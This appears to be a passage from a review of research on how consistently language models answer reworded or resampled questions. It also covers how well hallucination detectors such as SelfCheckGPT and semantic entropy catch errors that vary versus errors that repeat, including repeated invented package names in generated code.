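On the factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues compared the labels given to answers rather than the answers themselves. A model that names one wrong prizewinner under one wording and a different wrong prizewinner under another therefore counts as consistent, because both answers are labelled incorrect. A model that names a wrong prizewinner and then says that it does not know counts as inconsistent, because the label has changed, even though it has stated only one falsehood and never contradicted it.

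The mismatch rate counts only changes in an answer's label, such as from correct to incorrect, which makes it a poor way to compare models. GPT-4.1-mini appears twice as stable as GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, with 6.9% of its labels changing compared with 13.9%. But it answered 79.9% of the original questions incorrectly and declined only 4.4%, so it could have given a new wrong answer to each rewording of most questions without raising its mismatch rate. Qwen2.5-7B had an even lower rate, 1.8%, because it declined 97% of the questions.

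The mathematics results give some idea of how much variation the labels leave out. For these problems, the researchers also compared the numerical answers themselves, calculating the chance that two wordings of a problem produce different results (one minus the agreement rate). For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MATH-500, this was 0.13 when they compared only whether answers were right or wrong, but 0.35 when they counted different wrong numbers as different answers. For GPT-4.1, which got 94% of the problems right, the figure rose only from 0.03 to 0.05. The labels leave out more variation when a model is wrong more often. GPT-4.1 was wrong on half of the SimpleQA questions, so its answers there probably varied a good deal more than its labels did.

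For the same reason, the study cannot show how many of the SimpleQA errors were consistent. For about half of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave no correct answer under any rewording. It may have given the same wrong answer each time to many of these questions, or its wrong answers may have changed with the wording.

### Does a right answer under one wording show knowledge?

GPT-4.1 answered at least one rewording correctly for 49.2% of SimpleQA questions, and every rewording correctly for 25.0%. Faghih and colleagues call the difference a reliability gap. They take the higher figure as an approximation of what the model knows, and the lower one as an approximation of what it can reliably retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely in free text, because a model guessing the capital of France at random would have thousands of cities to choose from.

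That argument holds for a model that knows nothing, but a model with partial knowledge may be choosing among only a few candidates. If it has narrowed a date down to five years and makes a new random guess among them for each wording, at least one of eight answers will be right 83% of the time. The model would then seem to know the year but be unable to pick it out. Both figures also depend on the number of rewordings, because adding more can only raise the share of questions a model gets right at least once and lower the share it always gets right.

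A few rewordings that change a question's meaning could also widen the gap. On SimpleQA, people agreed with the automatic checks 96.9% of the time. If 3% of rewordings changed the meaning and each question had eight of them (the average on GSM8K was 8.4), about a fifth of the questions would have at least one such rewording. One is seldom enough to change a majority vote, but it is enough to stop a model from being right every time, so the 13.9% figure is more reliable than the 25.0% figure.

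The researchers tested a stricter filter on GSM8K, keeping only rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed close to 12.7%. The researchers conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter, which seems right for the weaker models. For the stronger ones, the stricter filter removed a third to a half of an already small effect. The researchers did not run this test on the factual questions.

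Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more stable on average over the four benchmarks. Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate for all six sizes of Qwen3 on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, it raised the rate for four of the six. With Qwen3 32B, 15.0% of SimpleQA labels changed without reasoning and 20.5% with it. A model can use reasoning to work out a sum again from any wording, but reasoning may not help it recall a name it never learned well.

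### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier work comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each.

The clearest example is Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Older scoring software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options instead of reading its reply. These probabilities can shift when a prompt template labels the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D, or asks for the reply in a set phrase. With this scoring method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the replies matched the right answer,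 the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also varied much less between templates.

Rigid scoring can also misgrade written answers. A common method for questions about stories counts the words that an answer shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" earns only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Switching to a language model as judge made little difference on a mathematics benchmark whose scoring software already recognized equivalent expressions.

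This is strong evidence against studies that rely on rigid matching. It is weaker evidence against Faghih and colleagues, who had language models grade answers by meaning and still found that labels changed. The two studies agree that overall accuracy changes little when the scoring is sound. But Hua and colleagues mainly measured how much overall accuracy varied between templates, which doesn't reveal gains and losses that cancel out.

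Their own data show that answers to individual questions can change between right and wrong when the prompt template changes. To check the automatic judge, they had three students grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, 27% of the questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. On GPQA-Diamond, where the model was Gemma-2, the figure was 48%. Rigid matching cannot explain these changes, because people graded the answers.

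On SimpleQA the figure was 12%, even though the templates there only put a sentence in front of the question, such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question," without rewording it. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which Faghih and colleagues also tested, so a rough comparison is possible. They found that it was right under some rewordings but not others on 14% of SimpleQA questions. The 12% is only six questions out of 50, so the two figures may be close by luck. Still, their similarity is hard to reconcile with the view that the instability is mostly an artifact.

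The objection applies more to ParaRel, because it also ranks a list of possible answers. But BERT can only answer by filling in the blank, so there is no fuller reply that the scoring could misrepresent.

### Current models on easy questions

The best evidence on the reliability of the leading models of late 2026 comes from a different kind of question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts most people would find easy. In one, the model gets a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front with no steam rising from them.

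*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test whose prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. Because these changes can alter the right answer, the researchers counted how often a model was right every time, over repeated attempts and over the variations, rather than comparing its answers with each other. This measure is similar to the "right on every rewording" column above, but it mixes resampling, rewording and small changes to the task.

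The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right every time, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Some of this drop would occur even if errors were random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

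All five also got at least one answer right in every family. Their mistakes on this test were intermittent, so repeating or slightly varying the question would have exposed them. Weaker models were far less dependable. For the worst of the 18, the share of families with at least one right answer was 80 percentage points higher than the share with every answer right.

Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts in a way that makes failures more common than on easy questions in general. They included an original prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 failed it in at least one of four attempts. Choosing easy tasks also left out most of the questions that a model would get wrong every time for lack of knowledge.

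Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A wrong count of coffee mugs is a false statement, but it comes from misreading a picture, not from lacking a fact. The exam shows that even the best current models can sometimes fail at things they are able to do, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra would change its answer if someone reworded a SimpleQA question.

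## Detecting hallucinations by asking the same question again

In the studies of rewording, researchers had an answer key to tell them which of a model's changing answers were right, but users normally don't have one. Several research groups have therefore tried to use the changes as a warning. Their software asks a model the same question several times, measures how much the answers differ, and flags those that differ a lot.

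### From variation to invention

The argument for these detectors has three premises.

1. If a model has learned the answer to a question, it gives that answer every time.
2. If it has not, it makes an answer up, and made-up answers vary from sample to sample.
3. What a model has learned is true.

If all three hold, an answer that varies is an invention and an answer that repeats is true.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why answers might behave this way. Given the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer". Given "John Smith is a", it spreads its probability over many occupations, so the one it generates is likely to be false.

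A detector can ask a model the same question several times and flag the answer if it varies, but this raises false alarms when known answers also vary. If the detector clears answers that repeat, it misses errors when the model repeats an invented answer or a false one it learned.

Results from the earlier sections count against these premises. Base models that reasoned through grade-school math problems often gave different answers to the same problem even when their most common answer was right, so a model does not always repeat an answer it knows. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its SimpleQA answers far more often than it was right. Unless abstentions explain the whole gap, the model either learned some falsehoods or repeatedly invented the same answers.

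### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed their detector for long passages from models whose text is the only output available. It scores each sentence separately. The software first has the model write a passage at temperature 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. In the version that worked best, a language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports a given sentence from the original passage. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. If five of the 20 samples support a sentence, it scores 0.75.

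To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and graded all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found 40% wholly wrong, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate. They then measured its average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, averaged over lenient and strict thresholds. Random flagging would score 73%, because 73% of the sentences contained an error. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%, while the best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 87.5%.

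Because so many of the sentences were false, a high score was fairly easy to get. It was harder to pick out the wholly wrong sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely invented. On that task, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2%, against 29.7% for random flagging. When the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65.3%.

No two long passages cover the same facts, so a sentence can look suspect even when nothing contradicts it. This happens, for example, when the original mentions a minor award that most of the samples leave out. Another version of the detector ignores omissions and weighs only support against outright contradiction. It did almost as well, at 92.5%.

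### Semantic entropy

For short answers, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring the spread of meanings directly. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question (they used ten).
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other when read with the question. A small language model trained to recognize entailment makes this judgment.
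3. Add up the probability p of each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

In their example, a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. If all three count as different answers, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers gives them a combined probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33. If the model had said "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", no answers would have been grouped and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

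Kuhn and colleagues tested this on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ten samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Invented answers varied more, but right answers also came with nearly one other meaning on average, so the model was not fully consistent even on answers it knew. Some of those extra meanings may be grouping mistakes, since the entailment model matched human labels on 92.7% of the TriviaQA pairs the researchers checked. On CoQA, where the model reads a passage before answering, the gap was narrower, with 1.77 meanings for wrong answers and 1.27 for right ones. Errors on CoQA are also closer to faithfulness errors than to hallucinations.

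Semantic entropy worked best at a sampling temperature of 0.5. At lower temperatures the samples were too alike to reveal much, and at higher temperatures the model made more mistakes.

### What AUROC measures

Kuhn and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. AUROC, the usual measure for these detectors, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

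AUROC compares one wrong answer with one right one, so it does not depend on how often the model is wrong, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, which is about what an AUROC of 0.79 allows. If half of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, the detector flags 350 wrong answers and 125 right ones, so about three flags in four are correct. If only 50 answers are wrong, it flags 35 wrong ones and about 240 right ones, so about seven flags in eight are false alarms. A detector could therefore keep the same AUROC but become much less useful as models improve.

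### Confabulations only

The method became widely known through *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues. The researchers set out to detect only one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulations. These are statements that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, might sometimes name the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

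Farquhar and colleagues set aside errors that look similar to a user but have different causes. A model may repeat a common misconception from its training data, state a falsehood in pursuit of a reward, or fail systematically in its reasoning. They think it unhelpful to group these errors with confabulations under one name, and they warn that their method does not help when a model's output is systematically bad.

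This restriction protects the argument from most counterexamples, because an invention that the model repeats isn't a confabulation and so doesn't count against the method. But it also makes it nearly true by definition that a measure of variation will find confabulations, since an error has to vary to be one. Experiments can still show how many of a model's errors vary, and how often its right answers vary as well.

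The main experiment gives only indirect evidence on this. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. They withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

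These scores count every wrong answer, not just confabulations. The researchers therefore treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, which is reasonable because errors that a model repeats lower the score. They also conclude that confabulations were a principal category of error, because semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on the models' internal states (0.687), which could in principle have caught other kinds of error too. This conclusion is weaker because the classifier may have been poor and the comparison, unlike some studies discussed later, doesn't count how many wrong answers were repeated.

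False alarms can also arise from differences in how specific the answers are, regardless of what the model knows. Llama 2 70B, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1 October 1998" in two samples and "1998" in another. The reference answer was 1998, so none of the samples was wrong. But "1998" does not entail "1 October 1998", so the software put the two answers in separate groups and predicted a confabulation.

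Semantic entropy also applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so the score is the same whether the user receives G12C or G12D. A high score can indicate that the model is uncertain about sotorasib, but not which answer is correct.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This avoids comparing passages that cover different facts, because every answer has to address the same one. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

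Some later work defines confabulation by its cause. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as answering without enough knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or conflicting replies. This definition assumes that a lack of knowledge leads to conflicting replies, but whether it always does needs to be tested.

Semantic entropy was still a standard point of comparison in 2026. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes it with only the entailment model changed. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts it to single claims. Its software takes 25 samples, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over those three groups. If all 25 samples contradict the claim, the entropy is zero, just as it is when all 25 support it, whereas SelfCheckGPT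 would give the contradicted claim its worst possible score.

### When two statements cannot both be true

In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) start from the firmer principle that if two statements contradict each other, at least one is false. This holds whatever the model has learned and requires none of the three premises. The minimum error rate derived from disagreement earlier rests on the same principle.

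A single text rarely contradicts itself, so the software has to elicit contradictions. In one example, a model's description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman includes the sentence "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." A small program reduces the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and deletes the object. The software then gives the model the start of the description and asks for a next sentence that fills the gap in "He; was born; _". ChatGPT wrote that he was born in 1960. A language model then explains whether the two sentences conflict and concludes with yes or no. If they do, it rewrites the original without the disputed part: "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

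The prompt for the second sentence must be specific enough that both sentences concern the same fact, but open enough for the model to answer differently. Mündler and colleagues found that asking the model to rephrase the original sentence constrained it too much, and asking it only to continue the text constrained it too little.

The researchers tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B. ChatGPT contradicted 17.7% of the sentences it had written, and 35.2% of its contradictions concerned facts that the researchers could not check against online text. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of contradictions it finds, was around 80%. At least one of two contradictory sentences must be false, but the model that looks for contradictions still makes mistakes about which sentences conflict.

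When two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction does not show which. Mündler and colleagues found that both were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions and exactly one was false in the rest. If the original and new sentences are equally likely to be the false one in those remaining cases, an original sentence that is contradicted is false about 82% of the time. The figure would be 50% if every contradiction had only one false sentence. Removing the contradicted part is therefore usually right, but it can also remove a true statement. For example, ChatGPT called the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles, then correctly called it the fourth. The revised text omits both claims and states only that the console came out in 2013.

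Checking for contradictions instead of differences would also have avoided the BSkyB false alarm, since "1998" and "1 October 1998" are compatible. A contradiction guarantees that at least one of the two sentences is false, but if they agree, both may still be false.

### Resampling compared with rewording

All these detectors keep the question fixed, or nearly so. Rewording it might expose more errors if models repeat some wrong answers only because the wording stays the same. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared resampling with rewording on 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several sizes of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Its six benchmarks included SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA.

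For resampling, they asked each question repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and calculated the agreement rate. For rewording, they did the same with paraphrases of the question. They also tried their own method, which adds an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the unchanged question. For example, they put a remark that artists can release EPs at any point in their careers before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the answers shifted. They also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. A small model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether two answers were the same.

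The table shows the SimpleQA averages across the 16 models. Here AUROC measures how well a signal separates the questions a model gets right at least half the time from the rest. Calibration error is again the average gap between the signal and the model's accuracy.

| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across resamples | 0.792 | 0.393 |
| Agreement across paraphrases | 0.773 | 0.411 |
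| Stability when context is added | 0.823 | 0.166 |
| Stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.778 |

The models' stated confidence was useless for ranking answers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the models reporting nearly 100% confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

The near tie between resampling and paraphrasing may mean that rewording adds little. At a temperature of 1, answers to paraphrases vary because of both the wording and the sampling, and sampling alone may reveal most of the model's uncertainty. Paraphrases that change a question's meaning would also add noise. But two signals with the same AUROC can flag different questions, and combining them would then work better than using either alone.

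The tie is doubtful, though. The paper's appendix gives four measures for each of 16 models, and on SimpleQA each model's paraphrasing figures differ from its resampling figures by a single constant, to within about 0.001. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, calibration error is 0.017 higher with paraphrasing and the other three measures are 0.017 lower. The constant is different for each model. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, calibration error is exactly 0.015 higher and the other measures exactly 0.020 lower for every model. It is hard to see how separate measurements could produce these patterns. Three of the other benchmarks don't show them, and paraphrasing also trails resampling slightly on those three: 0.634 to 0.643 on commonsense questions, 0.547 to 0.577 on high-school statistics and 0.828 to 0.858 on biographies. Those figures are a better basis for the comparison, but they come from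 the same study, which needs to be repeated.

The statistics scores are barely above chance for both signals. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, and the models had to reply with a single letter. A model guessing among so few options can easily pick the same wrong letter repeatedly, which undermines the assumption that made-up answers vary.

### Ranking well while badly calibrated

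On SimpleQA, adding context gave only a slightly better AUROC than resampling, but less than half the calibration error. One measure can improve much more than the other because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration error depends on their size.

Suppose a model gets a fifth of the questions right, and its agreement rate is 0.95 on every question it gets right and 0.85 on every question it gets wrong. Agreement then perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones, for an AUROC of 1. But the calibration error is around 0.7, because on four fifths of the questions the agreement rate is 0.85 while accuracy is near zero. Mistral Medium 3 shows a similar pattern, with an AUROC of 0.72 for resampling and a calibration error of 0.70.

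Agreement can therefore help someone decide which of these models' answers to check first. But converting agreement into the probability that an answer is right would require questions with known answers, which is the circularity Kirsch and Gal objected to.

The low calibration error for added context needs a caveat because the score Wu and colleagues use can be high even when a model's answers are unstable. They add the agreement rate among the original answers to the rate among the answers given with context, subtract twice the agreement rate between the two sets, and subtract half of the result from 1. If a model gives a different date every time under both conditions, all three rates are near zero and the score is close to 1, which is the score of a perfectly stable model. A simpler variant in the appendix avoids this by counting only how often an answer from one set matches an answer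 from the other. On SimpleQA it had an AUROC of 0.813 and a calibration error of 0.155, so the advantage over resampling does not depend on the flawed formula.

It also does not depend on carefully written context. Random snippets of web text still gave an AUROC of 0.801, though the calibration error rose to 0.247. The advantage in ranking did not hold for GPT-4.1 or either Gemini model on SimpleQA, where plain resampling had the higher AUROC.

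### Cost and reasoning models

Detectors that ask the same question repeatedly take 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer, according to *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Many samples open with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is", so the paper's method avoids computing those words again. This and a related shortcut made sampling up to three times faster with no loss in AUROC.

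That saving would probably shrink for models that reason at length before they answer, because their samples diverge early, before most of the text is generated. The GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro take so much time and computing power that Wu and colleagues ran them only on the statistics questions and left them out of the SimpleQA comparison. Every AUROC in this section comes from a model released in 2025 or earlier.

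Earlier results give conflicting evidence about how well the detectors would work. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that drew longer reasoning, which should make those errors easier to catch by resampling. Ding, however, found that reasoning made errors more consistent, so they should be harder to catch. Neither finding is enough to predict the AUROC, which also depends on how much a reasoning model's correct answers vary.

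## Errors that a model repeats

A detector that looks for variation between a model's answers misses any wrong answer that the model gives every time. This gap is more serious when more of the model's wrong answers repeat.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced *TruthfulQA*, the first benchmark aimed at errors of this kind. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate human text will give a high probability to falsehoods that people often write, which they call imitative falsehoods. For example, when asked how long a goldfish's memory is, GPT-3 answered three seconds. These errors should be stable, because a model repeatedly gives its high-probability answers.

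The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. To produce the first 437, the researchers put draft questions to the largest GPT-3 model several times with random sampling, and dropped those it consistently got right. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. GPT-3 did best with a prompt that told it to avoid common myths, but even then it avoided falsehoods on only 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. (Replies such as "I have no comment" count as truthful.)

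With the standard prompt, larger models did worse. The smallest GPT-3 avoided falsehoods on 37% of questions and the largest on 20%. But much of the smallest model's advantage came from uninformative replies. Only 14% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 18% for the largest.

Lin and colleagues graded one greedy answer per question, so the main scores do not show whether the errors repeat. When they reworded the questions, GPT-3 again said that goldfish have a three-second memory and that Texas bans driving barefoot, and the models' overall scores barely changed. These results suggest that errors repeat, but gains and losses can cancel out in an overall score, and Lin and colleagues give selected pairs of answers rather than a count of how many stayed the same.

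### Counting the repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's greedy answer to a question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They classed the error as consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, according to the entailment test that semantic entropy uses, and as inconsistent otherwise. They left out refusals.

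They applied this to nine models: five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, from 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. Similarly, Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a smaller share of larger models' errors on easy questions.

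The rule for a consistent error is less strict than it looks, because sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces variation. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model would give a wrong answer 90% of the time and one alternative 10% of the time, and that a single token decides between them. At 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 98.8%, and all 15 samples will repeat it about 83% of the time. A wrong answer with an 80% share at a temperature of 1 would still meet the rule about 40% of the time. Some of these consistent errors would probably vary if the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.

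Faulty answer keys are a second concern. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will look as if it is repeating an error, and making the model larger will not help. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all failed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the key marked wrong, and in six of those seven cases either the key was wrong or more than one option was right. The paper calls such cases exceptional, and most of the answer key was sound, but they are most common where models agree most strongly on an "error". Tan and colleagues checked 300 of their automatic grades by hand and disagreed with one, which suggests that the grading was accurate but is little evidence that the reference answers were correct.

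### What other detectors pick up

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several detectors separate each kind of error from right answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's assessment of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
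| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy detects consistent errors poorly, largely because of how those errors are defined. A consistent error varies very little between samples, while some right answers do vary, so the detector rates those right answers as more suspect than the errors. The 0.88 score also overstates how well the detector works, because the researchers selected the inconsistent errors for their variation.

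The two figures show how much a detector's overall score depends on the mix of errors. If both are measured against the same right answers, the AUROC over all errors is their average, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. For semantic entropy here, it would be about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were consistent and 0.67 if half were. If larger models make fewer inconsistent errors but as many consistent ones, the detector's score will fall even though it detects each kind as well as before.

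Among the other methods in the table, token probability is still closely related to consistency, since an answer that comes up 16 times out of 16 usually has a high probability. The table also covers models' judgments of their own answers and probes, which are small neural networks that the researchers train to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer is right. Both did worse on consistent errors in every comparison, across four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral) and both sets of questions, although nothing in the definition of a consistent error implies that they should.

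In the models that Tan and colleagues tested, internal states differ between right answers and repeated wrong ones, but less clearly than between right answers and errors that vary. When the researchers trained and tested a probe on the same set of questions, its AUROC on consistent errors was between 0.75 and 0.86, well above chance. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states may not carry enough information to reveal these errors, which is stronger than the results support.

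### Asking a second model

To detect consistent errors, Tan and colleagues use another model as a verifier. The verifier receives the question and the first model's answer, and a second probe scores the answer from the verifier's internal states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This needs only one pass through the verifier, whereas comparing sampled answers from two models takes 10 to 20 extra answers per question. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, with Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, the method raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

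The idea is based on the observation that different models repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one.

Research on correlated errors seems to point the other way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. (Some of these pairs may be closer relatives than they appear. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.9% of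 the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.)

The two results measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% also reflects the questions that Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than Qwen2.5-14B, got right. If Llama answered 80% of the questions correctly and repeated Qwen's mistake on half of the rest, the overlap would be 10%. Multiple-choice questions also make matches more likely, because they have few wrong options, some of which were written to be tempting.

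A low overlap like this shows that the second model is useful, but it doesn't show that the two models err independently, since the second might help simply because it stores more facts. In a comparison of verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825 on SciQ, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the score to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen as verifier, the score was 0.869, and the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's probe. Using the large Llama instead of the large Qwen, and so a different model family, added about 0.01, while using the large Llama instead of the small one added about 0.03.

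Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reached a similar view from 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims, and studied how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, that probability is

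p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When the researchers read the models' judgments with probes, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. This reduces shared errors only a little. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, two models with unrelated errors would both accept 4% of them. A correlation of 0.36 raises that share to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. The measured share fell less, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate second model reduces shared errors more reliably than choosing one from another company.

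Checking for logical contradictions exposes some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were as consistent as a correct pair.

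### Invented software packages

Programmers add ready-made code to their projects by naming a package in a public registry, and models that write code sometimes name packages that do not exist. These errors are easy to verify by looking up the name in the registry. If a model keeps inventing the same name, an attacker can register it and wait for people to install the attacker's code.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. Of the 2.23 million package names the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was about 5% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and 22% for the open models.

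One study took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times, using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and only some of the time in the remaining 18%. A name that a model invents every time is more likely to appear in the first round and so enter the sample. The 43% therefore describes the inventions that a user is likely to meet, and would be lower if each distinct name counted equally.

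If a model repeats the same errors, reducing randomness should do little to prevent them, and two tests support this. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted models to their more probable tokens, invented package names became slightly more common. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared default sampling with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, on eight models. Across the models, the share of Python package names that were invented fell by only about a fifth, from 24.7% under default sampling to 19.3% under greedy decoding.

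The invented names differed between models, as Tan and colleagues' finding would predict. In Spracklen and colleagues' data, 81% of the names each came from only one model. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which examined code from five newer models, likewise found that their mistakes tended to be one-off names rather than a single name that all five invented. This helps anyone comparing models, but it does not show whether one of these models would invent the same name again if given the same prompt.

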